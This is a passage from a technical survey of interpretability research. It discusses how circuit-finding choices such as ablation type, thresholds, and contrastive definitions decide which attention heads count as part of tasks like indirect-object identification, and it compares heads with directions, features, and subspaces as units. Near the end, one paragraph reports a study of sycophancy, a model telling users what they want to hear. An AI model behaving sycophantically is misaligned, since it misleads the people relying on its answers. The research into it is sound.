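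For induction in Pythia-1B, a cutoff of 50 times the baseline selects three heads, 30 times selects six, and 10 times selects eleven. The three-head version captured 94% of the full effect, but the intact model scored only 4.05% on the test. There was little performance to lose, so the measurement provides little evidence about weak contributors.

Heads with similar attention patterns may not have similar effects. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, applied the approach to IOI in three models with about a billion active parameters each. The name-mover candidates were the five heads whose attention at the end of the sentence most favoured the indirect object over the subject. The S-inhibition candidates were five heads that attended mainly to the subject. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often the model's top prediction was the right name.

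| Model | Normal accuracy | Name-mover pattern ablated | S-inhibition pattern ablated | Previous-token pattern ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 90.4% | +7 | −33 | −82 |
| OLMo-1B | 87.8% | −17 | −32 | +6 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 58.6% | −18 | +1 | +26 |

In Pythia-1B, the five heads that look like name movers seem to be unnecessary or even harmful. Ablating them alone did no damage and even improved accuracy, but the improvement may be noise, since ablating random heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0.

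Xu classifies the name-mover candidates as correlates of the task, not causes, but another experiment in the same paper makes that hard to accept. When Xu removed the name-mover and S-inhibition candidates together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the logit difference went from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name had the higher logit. Removing the S-inhibition candidates alone had lowered accuracy by 33 points. Removing the name-mover candidates as well therefore lowered it by another 20, as we would expect if they were redundant contributors.

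The choice of replacement may also have hidden some effects. Xu describes replacing each head's output with its average over a batch of IOI sentences in both orders. Like the average in the third row of the first table, this one keeps the information that a name is repeated.

In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition candidates hardly changed accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. They would therefore be included in the circuit if the measure were logit difference, but not if it were accuracy.

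(Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't perform IOI. The model in question appears to be a replica trained on different text, and the result doesn't conflict with Wang and colleagues' 99.3%.)

Another shortcut selects heads by the information in their outputs. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, trained a small network to assign each head's output on each prompt to one of 200 codes. They used only five IOI sentences and five three-name sentences. A head's score is the share of its codes that appear only for IOI sentences, and the circuit consists of the heads that score above a cutoff.

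O'Neill and Bui's method agreed with the hand-made IOI circuit better than ACDC did. It also picked up the negative name movers, because its score doesn't depend on whether a head helps or harms the answer. But the method selects heads without ablating anything, so a head whose output differs between the two kinds of sentence can be included even if no later component uses the difference. The method is therefore good for listing outside heads that carry task information, but poor for deciding which of them contribute.

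### Other sentences, other circuits

A circuit found on one kind of prompt may leave out something that matters only on another. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts that repeat both names. In one example, "Mary was happy" comes between the trip to the store and the sentence in which John gives the drink. A mechanism that only rules out repeated names should fail here. They also tried a version in which Mary's name appears three times.

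| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit does much better than the full model because the test removes the signal that Mary's name is repeated. In the full model, the duplicate-token and induction heads can respond to the second appearance of either name, and S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the two. In the circuit, mean ablation deletes those heads' output everywhere except at John's second appearance. Head 8.6 then attends mainly to John, which leads the name movers to avoid attending to his name. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking and describe it as a by-product of the test.

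New circuits found on the altered sentences contained the same heads as the original. They shared 92% and 85% of their connections with it, and the added connections came from the extra tokens. So the original circuit had the right heads for these sentences but left out some of what those heads do. Neither a list of head names nor the original IOI sentences, in which Mary's name appears only once, would reveal that omission.

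Results also vary among ordinary IOI sentences. The circuit scored higher when the subject came first than when the indirect object did, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports, and the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points. A head that helps with one order and harms the other could average out to nothing. (The ACC++ circuits of GPT-2 small also grouped by the order of the names.)

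Averaging the logit differences before comparing them can hide this variation. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. But on the individual sentences it recovers 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gives a substantially higher figure for their circuit.

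### When several circuits pass

If different prompts yield different circuits, the model may be using different mechanisms, or the search may be returning different but equivalent parts of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tried to distinguish these explanations with a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. The words came from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control. Running ACDC on three samples from each of these five conditions, in each of five Pythia models, gave 75 circuits.

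Circuits for different bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger. These differences may not reflect specialisation, because connections found only with rare words also improved performance on common ones, and vice versa. Repeated runs within a single band also produced different circuits. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

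To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers ran them on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests found separate mechanisms. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, as in the copying task, the circuits had different connections but shared a core that was nearly sufficient on its own. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, though they didn't test for specialisation at particular token positions or within components.

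A head may therefore be outside the circuit only because of which words were in the sample. The common core is more stable, but it is biased against interchangeable heads. If two heads can replace each other and each appears in half of the runs, neither appears in most of them, so the core leaves out both. The 99% figure suggests that such omissions reduce accuracy only slightly on this task. The omitted heads may still contribute, since 99% refers to the circuits' performance and small contributions often leave the top prediction unchanged.

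Moving the threshold one step up or down changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three, but changed how well they worked on other bands by at most 5.5 percentage points. So circuits of very different sizes supported the same conclusion about the mechanism, even though they included different components.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reviews a study by Méloux and colleagues, who tested every possible circuit in very small networks trained on logical functions. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and the number of such circuits grew rapidly with network size.

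Wang and colleagues' OR example makes it less surprising that several circuits can be faithful. In that example, either circuit alone would fail the completeness test, and only their union would pass. Much of the non-uniqueness may therefore come from asking for the smallest circuit that works. Researchers can combine the circuits from repeated runs to learn which heads the model can use, or keep only what the runs have in common to get a short, stable description. Reporting how often each head appears would serve both purposes and show which heads lie near the boundary.

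The table lists the choices with the heads they affect most.

| Choice | What it can hide | Heads it tends to exclude or admit |
|---|---|---|
| Average over three-name sentences | Whatever these share with IOI sentences | Excludes heads that only signal that a name comes next |
| Average over IOI sentences | The fact that a name is repeated | Excludes heads that only signal repetition |
| Zero ablation | Whether the head supplied information or a constant offset | Admits heads with a large constant output |
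| Resampling from prompts with the opposite answer | The difference between a missing signal and a reversed one | Admits weaker heads, because the change is larger |
| Ablating whole heads | Opposite effects through different receivers | Excludes heads whose effects cancel |
| Summing signed effects over positions | Opposite effects at different positions | Excludes heads that help at one token and harm at another |
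| Summing absolute effects over positions | How concentrated an effect is | Admits heads that do a little at many tokens |
| A threshold on one deletion at a time | The total of many small losses | Excludes weak heads, and can split identical ones |
| Maximising the logit difference | Opposition to the right answer | Excludes negative heads |
| Counting right answers | Changes in the model's margin | Excludes heads that affect only the margin |
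| Selecting by attention pattern | What the head does to the answer | Admits lookalikes, and excludes contributors with vague patterns |
| Selecting by differences in output | Whether anything later reads the output | Admits heads whose information goes unused |
| One search on one set of prompts | Interchangeable routes | Excludes whichever equivalent heads the search dropped |

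## Does a head that serves many tasks belong to the circuit of one?

The choices in the last section affect whether a head seems to matter for a task, but not whether it is specific to that task. Head 0.1 in GPT-2 small, for example, is a duplicate-token head in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found that the model also relies on it to continue sequences such as "February, March, April". Removing the head reduced the model's performance by between 44% and 79%, depending on the type of sequence. So it's unclear how much head 0.1's presence in the IOI circuit explains about IOI.

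### Two definitions

An inclusive definition puts a head in the circuit for task A if the behaviour depends on it, whatever else the head does. A contrastive definition keeps only the heads that distinguish A from a matched alternative, B. If $D_A(h)$ is the performance lost on A when head $h$ is ablated, and $\tau$ is a cutoff, the two conditions are

$$D_A(h)\ge\tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_A(h)-D_B(h)\ge\tau$$

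The inclusive definition counts general-purpose heads as part of the circuit because a circuit is supposed to produce the behaviour by itself, and it can't do that without them. Faithfulness tests rely on this definition, since they ablate everything outside the circuit. However, circuits for different tasks may then contain mostly the same heads, so a list of the heads reveals little about any one task.

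The contrastive definition is more useful for changing one behaviour without damaging others. But the result depends on the choice of B, and the heads that remain usually can't perform the task alone. If B is too similar to A, the comparison also removes the mechanism being studied. For example, comparing IOI with another task that requires ruling out a repeated name could remove the S-inhibition heads.

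Most published circuits mix the two. Researchers usually don't subtract the effects on another task, but comparing the original prompts with reference prompts already hides whatever both sets share.

### One head in three comparisons

Lan and colleagues studied sequences of numerals, number words and months in GPT-2 small. They removed components one at a time, replacing each one's activation with its average over prompts where the sequence was scrambled, such as "8 1 4" instead of "1 2 3". They measured performance as the logit difference between the next member of the sequence and the last one given, and kept a component if removing it brought performance below 80% of the full model's.

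They then called a head important if removing it from the combined circuit cost at least 20% of performance on all three tasks. Four heads qualified:

| Head | Loss on numerals | Loss on number words | Loss on months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Head 7.11 carries information about the sequence to the last token, and its attention pattern suggests that it also acts as a previous-token head. Whether it belongs to the months circuit depends on the comparison:

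| Months in order compared with | Evidence | Is 7.11 in the contrastive circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled months | Replacing its output with the average from scrambled prompts costs 45% | Yes |
| Numerals in order | Removing it costs 45% on months and 42% on numerals | No |
| IOI | It isn't among the 26 heads in the IOI circuit | Probably |

The last answer is only probable because a head left out of the IOI circuit may still have some effect on IOI.

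A head can also be important for every task and still pass a contrastive test. Removing head 4.4, which detects neighbouring members of a sequence, lowers performance by 40 percentage points more on months than on numerals. With a cutoff of 20 points, it is the only one of the four heads that stays in the months circuit when numerals are the comparison. The reverse comparison would exclude it from the numerals circuit, although removing it lowers performance on numerals by a third.

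The number of shared heads also depends on the threshold. Lan and colleagues lowered it from 20% to 12% for Llama-2-7B, and three heads qualified. Only one of these, head 20.17, would have qualified at 20%.

Ablating the heads found for any one type of sequence in Llama-2-7B also made the model fail on 92–100% of two-digit addition and subtraction problems. Ablating random heads made it fail on 20–33%. This is good evidence that the heads matter for more than sequences, but they may not be specific to arithmetic. To find out, we would need to know how the same ablation affects performance on a task without numbers.

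### What does 78% overlap mean?

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick chose a less obvious pair of tasks when they repeated the IOI search in GPT-2 medium. In their Colored Objects task, the prompt gives a solved example, then describes, for instance, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. The model always chose one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

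Merullo and colleagues found 32 heads across the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, of which 25 (78%) belong to both. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover appear only in the IOI circuit, and three "content gatherers" appear only in the Colored Objects circuit. The 25 shared heads therefore make up 89% of the 28 heads in the Colored Objects circuit.

The content gatherers attend to the question and steer the mover heads toward the right colour. In IOI, the inhibition heads instead steer the mover heads away from the wrong name. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, close to the one in three expected by chance. Blocking the same attention in random heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

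The inhibition heads were active in Colored Objects too, but they attended to all the colours instead of just the wrong ones. Replacing their outputs even improved the logit difference by 1–3%. To test whether the inhibition heads could still steer the mover heads, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads (in layers 12 and 13) and the negative mover (in layer 19) to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

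| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. The researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, so 93.7% doesn't measure what the model can do unaided. But unlike a list of important heads, the experiment shows that the connection from the inhibition heads to the movers works in both tasks, even though the model doesn't use it well in Colored Objects.

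The overlap figure also depends on what the search could find. Merullo and colleagues describe prompt pairs that differ only in the repeated name for IOI, and only in the object asked about for Colored Objects. Everything before that point is identical, so a previous-token head whose contribution comes earlier can't show an effect. Such a head could be essential to both tasks and still be missing from both circuits.

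To check that a high overlap isn't inevitable, Merullo and colleagues examined two other tasks. One asks for a year later than a given year, and its circuit shared 3 of 18 components with the IOI circuit. The other asks for a country's capital, and its circuit shared 4 of 16. But nine of the components in each circuit are MLPs, which the IOI search didn't patch. Among attention heads alone, the overlaps are 3 of 9 and 4 of 7. Both are still well below 89%, but the capitals task shares more than half of its heads with IOI.

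Two tasks that share many heads may still have only one stage of the computation in common. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out that two tasks that both require a yes-or-no answer may share the processing of the answer rather than the weighing of evidence. Similarly, IOI and Colored Objects both end by copying a word from the prompt, so we would expect them to share mover heads.

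How much the tasks appear to overlap also depends on the strength of the heads compared. In Gemma-9B, *K-MSHC* (2025) found little overlap between tasks among the heads its searches selected most consistently. A researcher who compared only these "super-heads" would conclude that the tasks have mostly separate circuits.

### Consistent circuits that aren't specific

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested overlap more widely, using five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice question about colours, and easy and difficult science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits.

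They scored components with EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). EAP-IG is a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the original and altered prompts, and RelP changes how the gradients pass through the model.

A circuit is consistent if most of each prompt's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. It is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. With $\Delta_A(C)$ for the accuracy lost on task A when circuit $C$ is ablated, the specificity gap is

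$$\Delta_A(C_A)-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\ne A}\Delta_A(C_B)$$

| Units in the circuit | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons were much more task-specific, but few of their neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. These results come from zero ablation, and mean ablation gave similar ones.

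This is a serious problem for inclusive circuits, but the evidence is more about MLP blocks than about heads. Gemma-2 2B has 26 MLP blocks. On an average IOI prompt, 22 of the 24 components in EAP-IG's top 10% were MLP blocks. Lists that include most of the MLP blocks are bound to be similar, whatever the task.

All six task circuits found with EAP-IG in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, made up of 14 MLP blocks and only three of the model's 672 heads. One of these heads, 4.10, put 76% of its attention on the beginning-of-text token, an attention sink. Head 15.18 attended mostly to the body of the prompt, with 47% of its attention on the names in the IOI task and 34% on the digits in the addition task.

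How much two circuits share also depends on how researchers score the components. With EAP-IG and a 10% cutoff, pairs of tasks shared 83–88% of their combined components in the Gemma models and 45–49% in the others. With RelP, they shared 11–31% in every model and at every cutoff. Changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

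A contrastive definition of a circuit has to compare a component's effects on the two tasks, as the formula above does. Deleting the shared components from the list doesn't reliably isolate those specific to one task. Li and Subramani tested the components exclusive to one circuit in each pair, using a stricter definition that required a component to appear for every prompt. For addition, ablating these components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating them harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more, and in IOI it had little effect.

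Li and Subramani also suggest that we may be wrong to expect separate circuits. Training could favour reusable routines, in which case the shared core is worth studying for its own sake.

### Partly shared circuits

Sharing heads between tasks is often a matter of degree. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied a distraction effect in Llama-3.1-8B. The model becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo" to a question about the capital of China if the prompt first includes the fact that Tokyo is the capital of Japan. They covered 19 types of relation, such as country and capital, and searched for heads whose ablation reduces this effect.

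They selected 80 heads at a time and measured recovery, where 1 means ablation restores all of the lost preference for the right answer. Average recovery was 1.46 for heads selected using all the relations together, 1.40 for heads selected for the relation being tested, and only 0.08 for heads that the separate searches rarely found. The search for one relation therefore mostly found heads that also work for others.

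But some of the effect depended on the relation. Heads selected for a relation worked much better on it than heads selected for other relations. When Zheng and Shi took the best heads for each family of related relations and excluded the 80 shared ones, the remaining heads still had a recovery of 0.96. A contrastive circuit that left out the shared heads would omit some of the strongest contributors, but listing only the shared heads would miss others that can produce much of the same effect.

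### A shared head may carry different signals

Comparing losses head by head can't show whether a head does the same thing in both tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, compared two tasks that are about as closely matched as an experiment allows. They gave models identical facts about which connections exist between points A, B and C, and changed only the instruction. The models had to determine either whether a path runs from A to C through B or whether A connects to C directly.

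They shifted one head's output by a fixed amount and measured the response in later components. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first selected head's influence on the third more than doubled under the direct-connection instruction, from 0.011 to 0.024. Its influence on the second almost disappeared, going from −0.015 to 0.001.

Mohapatra and Bassett tested Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B with two instructions, each asking about a different fact. They kept the written instruction fixed and edited an early activation so that the model answered the other question. The same heads then responded more to the other fact. The effect of one head's output on a later head also changed, clearly in Gemma but only slightly in Qwen. Allowing for this change reduced the error in predicting the later head's response by 54% in Gemma and 5% in Qwen.

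*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction for heads that represent which task the model should perform. When a prompt presented the same task in a different style, on average 73% of these heads were the same, and their outputs matched too. When a head served different tasks, its outputs often differed, much as the signals did between languages in mGPT.

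Different heads can also do the same job. In GPT-2 XL, none of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on IOI was among the top ten for Colored Objects. But Merullo and colleagues found that five of those ten heads acted as movers or negative movers in both tasks, which shows a shared function but not necessarily a shared direction.

Both situations can mislead a contrastive test based on whole heads. If IOI and another task use the same head through different directions, ablating the head harms both tasks. The test therefore excludes it from the IOI circuit, even though the signal it sends in IOI is specific to IOI. If two tasks use different heads that write along the same direction, the test counts each head as specific to its task, even though the later head receives the same kind of signal in both.

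The content gatherers and inhibition heads in GPT-2 medium may use the same direction, since both steer the mover heads by changing the mover heads' queries. Researchers could check by measuring what the content gatherers write along the inhibition heads' direction. If the content gatherers write along it with the opposite sign, the two circuits share that direction as well as the mover heads that read from it.

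## Should a circuit be made of heads, directions or subspaces?

If the content gatherers do write along the inhibition heads' direction, a list of heads can't show it. It also can't show that one head sends different signals in two tasks. Both problems come from treating the head as the smallest part of a circuit. Researchers have tried other units, some smaller than a head and some that span many heads, and each changes what it means to leave a head out of the circuit.

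### Heads

Heads are convenient units because they are fixed parts of the architecture. Anyone can ablate head 8.6 of GPT-2 small without training anything first, and two research groups that refer to head 8.6 mean the same weights.

But most heads do more than one job. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al. (2024) listed the ten features most associated with each head in GPT-2 small, using a method described below. All ten were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of heads perform at least two tasks. Head 10.2, a backup name mover in the IOI circuit, also copies digits from earlier in a text and completes web addresses. Ablating it affected the model's loss on both of these tasks more than ablating any other head in layer 10 did.

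A list of heads also describes only one trained model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared training runs that started from different random weights and found that heads in the middle layers were the least stable, while the residual stream was comparatively stable.

One response is to keep the head as the unit and study it more broadly. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for investigating individual heads in large models. The tool can reveal a head's other functions but doesn't separate them.

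### Singular directions inside a head

Merullo and colleagues split heads into singular directions to study the channels between them. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, use the same kind of decomposition to ask how many things a single head does, and they extend it to MLPs. They give each direction a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. For a direction that writes to the residual stream, the mask mixes the original input $x$ with the input $x^{*}$ from an altered prompt:

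$$\sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^\top\bigl(m_k\,x+(1-m_k)\,x^{*}\bigr)$$

A mask of 1 leaves the direction alone, and a mask of 0 patches it completely. (For the directions a head uses to compare positions, the mask only scales the direction down.) Training then looks for the masks that minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p_m)+\lambda\sum_k m_k$$

where $p$ is the full model's output distribution and $p_m$ the masked model's. The first term penalises changes in the output, and the second charges a price $\lambda$ for every direction kept.

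On IOI in GPT-2 small, keeping about 9% of the directions gave an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model, and the exact match between the two models' outputs was 0.77. On a task about predicting larger numbers, Ahmad and colleagues kept about 5% of the directions and describe the effect on performance as minimal, but the smaller model's output usually differed from the full model's (the exact match was 0.33). Several numbers can be correct in that task, so a mismatch isn't always an error.

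Their best result is an analysis of name mover 9.6, which separates three functions:

- Direction 1 responds to the first token of the text 20 to 25 times as strongly as to later ones.
- Direction 7 separates names from actions. Its average value was 3.5 on names and −4.4 on words such as "went" and "gave".
- Direction 28 responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. In one sentence it scored 5.2 on the first "Kevin" and 2.1 on the second.

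None of the three identifies the name that appears only once. They better explain why head 9.6 attends to names than why it attends to the correct one.

Singular directions may also be the wrong way to divide a head. Franco and Crovella argue in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that each feature a head responds to is more likely to be a combination of a few singular directions than to match one of them. A head could then respond to more features than it has singular directions. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as separate functions and have not yet established each direction's causal role.

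They report masks near zero on every direction for heads outside the circuit, and high masks on several directions for the known IOI heads. The penalty could push the outside heads' masks to near zero even if those heads contributed a little, so the result doesn't show that they do nothing. In the earlier invented example, dropping the strongest named head lowers the attention to Mary by 0.060, and dropping one of the eight outside heads lowers it by 0.003. The penalty for keeping either is the same $\lambda$, so training would remove the outside heads first, although together they supply 30% of the signal.

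Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 of these directions for comparing positions and 65 for writing, which makes 18,576 across all heads. A researcher who builds a circuit from them still needs a cutoff for deciding which to include, and has to apply it thousands of times.

### Features that combine the heads of a layer

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions are called features. Kissane and colleagues trained one for each layer of GPT-2 small on the joined outputs of all twelve heads, $z$, taken just before the matrix $W_O$:

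$$z=\sum_i f_i(z)\,d_i+b+\varepsilon$$

Here $d_i$ is a feature's direction, $f_i$ is its strength (zero for most features on any given token), $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Apart from a constant, the input that determines a feature's strength is a sum over heads:

$$w_i\cdot z=\sum_h w_{i,h}\cdot z_h$$

Each head in the layer supplies one term, whether or not anyone has named it in a circuit.

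The best result for IOI is about what the position signal encodes, which Wang and colleagues had not determined. Three features in layer 5 mattered for the task. They responded to repeated names that had previously come before or after the word "and", which suggested that the signal encodes whether John first appeared before or after "and".

To test this without the autoencoder, Kissane and colleagues patched the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of John. The replacement outputs came from prompts with different names, an extra sentence at the start and extra words between the two mentions of the repeated name, which stayed on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zero-ablating those outputs gives 0%. When the replacement prompts differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", it kept 43%.

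This experiment patched every head in both layers, so the researchers could identify the signal without deciding which heads belonged to the circuit. For the same reason, it doesn't show how much of the signal came from heads outside the circuit.

Features can also explain why a head is outside a circuit that contains a similar head. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but only 5.5 is in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. The features associated with 5.1 suggested that it responds mainly to repeated sequences of at least two tokens. When Kissane and colleagues shortened the repeats to a single token, 5.1's average attention to the token predicted by induction fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43. The IOI sentences repeat only one name, so 5.1 probably responds little to them.

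The main drawback is the error term $\varepsilon$. With the autoencoders in place, GPT-2 small kept 76–99% of the performance it would lose if the layer were zero-ablated, depending on the layer. It kept 83% in layer 7 and 76% in layer 8, where the S-inhibition heads are. A weak signal from an outside head could end up in $\varepsilon$ and never appear as a feature. Each layer also has its own dictionary, so heads in layers 7 and 8 can't share a feature even if they write along the same direction. The features also describe what heads write but don't explain what determines where they attend.

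*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, describes an analysis that connects the two. It fixes a receiving head, varies the sending head, and splits each sender's effect on the receiver's query into contributions from each feature. For name mover 9.9, this would give a table of how much every earlier head, including those outside the circuit, contributes through each feature.

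*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that the combined outputs of an attention layer have a low-rank structure, and presents this as a challenge for sparse dictionaries. If a layer's outputs vary along fewer directions than the residual stream has, its heads probably overlap more in practice than one would expect from the earlier count of dimensions.

### Components of the weights

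Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights instead of the activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent of a weight matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction, as in a singular value decomposition, but there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has dimensions. Training favours subcomponents that add up to the original weights, with only a few necessary on any one token. In a small four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were in use per token.

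The method counts pieces as unnecessary only if the output stays nearly the same whichever combination of them is removed, fully or partly. Training searches for the combinations that change the output most. Two pieces that cancel each other both count as necessary, because removing either one alone changes the output. By this rule, the fourteen heads in Pythia-410M would count as necessary, even though removing them together appeared to do nothing. If two pieces are redundant, so that either is enough alone, researchers can discard one but not both.

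The matrices cover all the heads in a layer, so a subcomponent can span several heads. In layer 1, no query or key subcomponent was confined to a single head. The strongest query-key pair directs attention to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent of this pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that otherwise attended to them strongly, not only in the one researchers would call the previous-token head.

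Bushnaq and colleagues then asked whether these heads move the same information. They compared the subspaces that the heads read from and write to, giving more weight to directions along which the data vary more. The read subspaces overlapped about as much as those of random matrices or slightly less, and the write subspaces overlapped about as much or slightly more. Heads with similar attention patterns may therefore write mostly to different subspaces, so similar patterns don't establish that the heads share a channel.

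The evidence is weak, as Bushnaq and colleagues say themselves. An overall comparison can also miss a narrow channel, as the projection kernel can.

By contrast, *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) reports that previous-token heads and induction heads communicate through a shared low-dimensional subspace. Swapping the output-value matrices among the previous-token heads, or the query-key matrices among the induction heads, did little harm to the model's predictions. Removing the shared subspace from the attention calculation and keeping only that subspace had large, opposite effects on accuracy. The two results are compatible if heads share a few directions and differ in the rest. They also come from different experiments, so neither establishes how often heads share subspaces.

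Parameter decomposition currently loses a lot of the model's performance. The small model's loss was 2.71 originally, 2.72 with all the subcomponents in place, and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the necessary ones. The original model had reached that last range after about 8–12% of its training compute. Removing the worst combination of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents found in a 20-step search gave a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output, and a 160-step search raised it to 25. Some of the lost performance may well consist of the small contributions that matter for heads outside the circuit.

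Parameter subcomponents have one advantage over learned dictionaries. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which are learned dictionaries for MLPs, used more features as their dictionaries grew. A circuit boundary drawn around transcoder features can therefore depend on dictionary size.

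### Finding the subspace first

Researchers can start with a piece of information instead of with components, find the subspace that carries it, and then ask which heads use that subspace. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) does part of this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the paper's stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model gets a question about what one of them believes a container holds.

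They proposed that the model marks each character, object and drink as first or second and uses these marks to find the answer. To look for a mark at a given layer and token, they collected residual stream vectors from 500 examples and computed their singular vectors. They then trained a mask to keep the few singular vectors that, when patched from another story, changed the answer as their hypothesis predicted.

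In one test, the right answer to the original story was "coffee", its second drink. Another story had different drinks, and its answer was "tea", its first drink. Patching the subspace from that story into the original at the final token in layers 34–52 made the model answer "beer", the original story's first drink. "Beer" was not the answer to either story, so the patch must have carried the mark for "first" rather than a word. After layer 56, patching carried the word "tea" itself.

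The mask can only keep or drop whole singular vectors of ordinary activations, so it has less freedom than a trained direction to create the subspace illusion. But the training still maximises the desired answer's logit, which could inflate the effect. Reassuringly, patching the whole residual stream produced the same change of answer.

Prakash and colleagues then ranked every head by how strongly its queries read from the subspace:

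$$\lVert \tilde W_Q^{h}\,S\rVert_F$$

The columns of $S$ are the directions in the subspace, and $\tilde W_Q^{h}$ is the head's query matrix after normalisation. The heads that scored highest were in later layers, as expected from the patching results. A similar ranking used the heads' value matrices and the subspace that holds the answer. Both rankings cover only heads that read from a subspace. Both are also computed from the weights alone, so a high score doesn't show that a head uses the information in these stories.

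To find the heads that write, researchers could project the residual stream onto the same subspace and split it by component:

$$S^\top x=S^\top e+\sum_h S^\top o^h+\sum_m S^\top m$$

The terms are the same as in the earlier sum for the name mover's query, except that the subspace $S$ replaces the single direction $r$. Every head gets a share, and the shares add up to the total. The split is harder to interpret if the model moves the information to other directions between layers, and Prakash and colleagues fitted a separate subspace at each layer.

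This approach requires a good hypothesis about what the information is, and prompts that change only that information. It also may not lead to a short list of heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied three modes of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One mode had the most concentrated encoding in the residual stream, and adding its top few directions reproduced nearly all of the behaviour. But the model had no heads dedicated to that mode and computed it through general-purpose heads that it also used for the other modes.

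### When only the sum makes sense

In some models, individual heads may have no sensible description. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) studies transformers trained on artificial sequences that combine several independent processes, for which the correct calculation is known. The model keeps the information about each process in its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, but the heads don't have to divide the work by process.

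In an invented example, two heads can attend to two earlier positions. One of two subspaces should receive information only from position 1, and the other only from position 2.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
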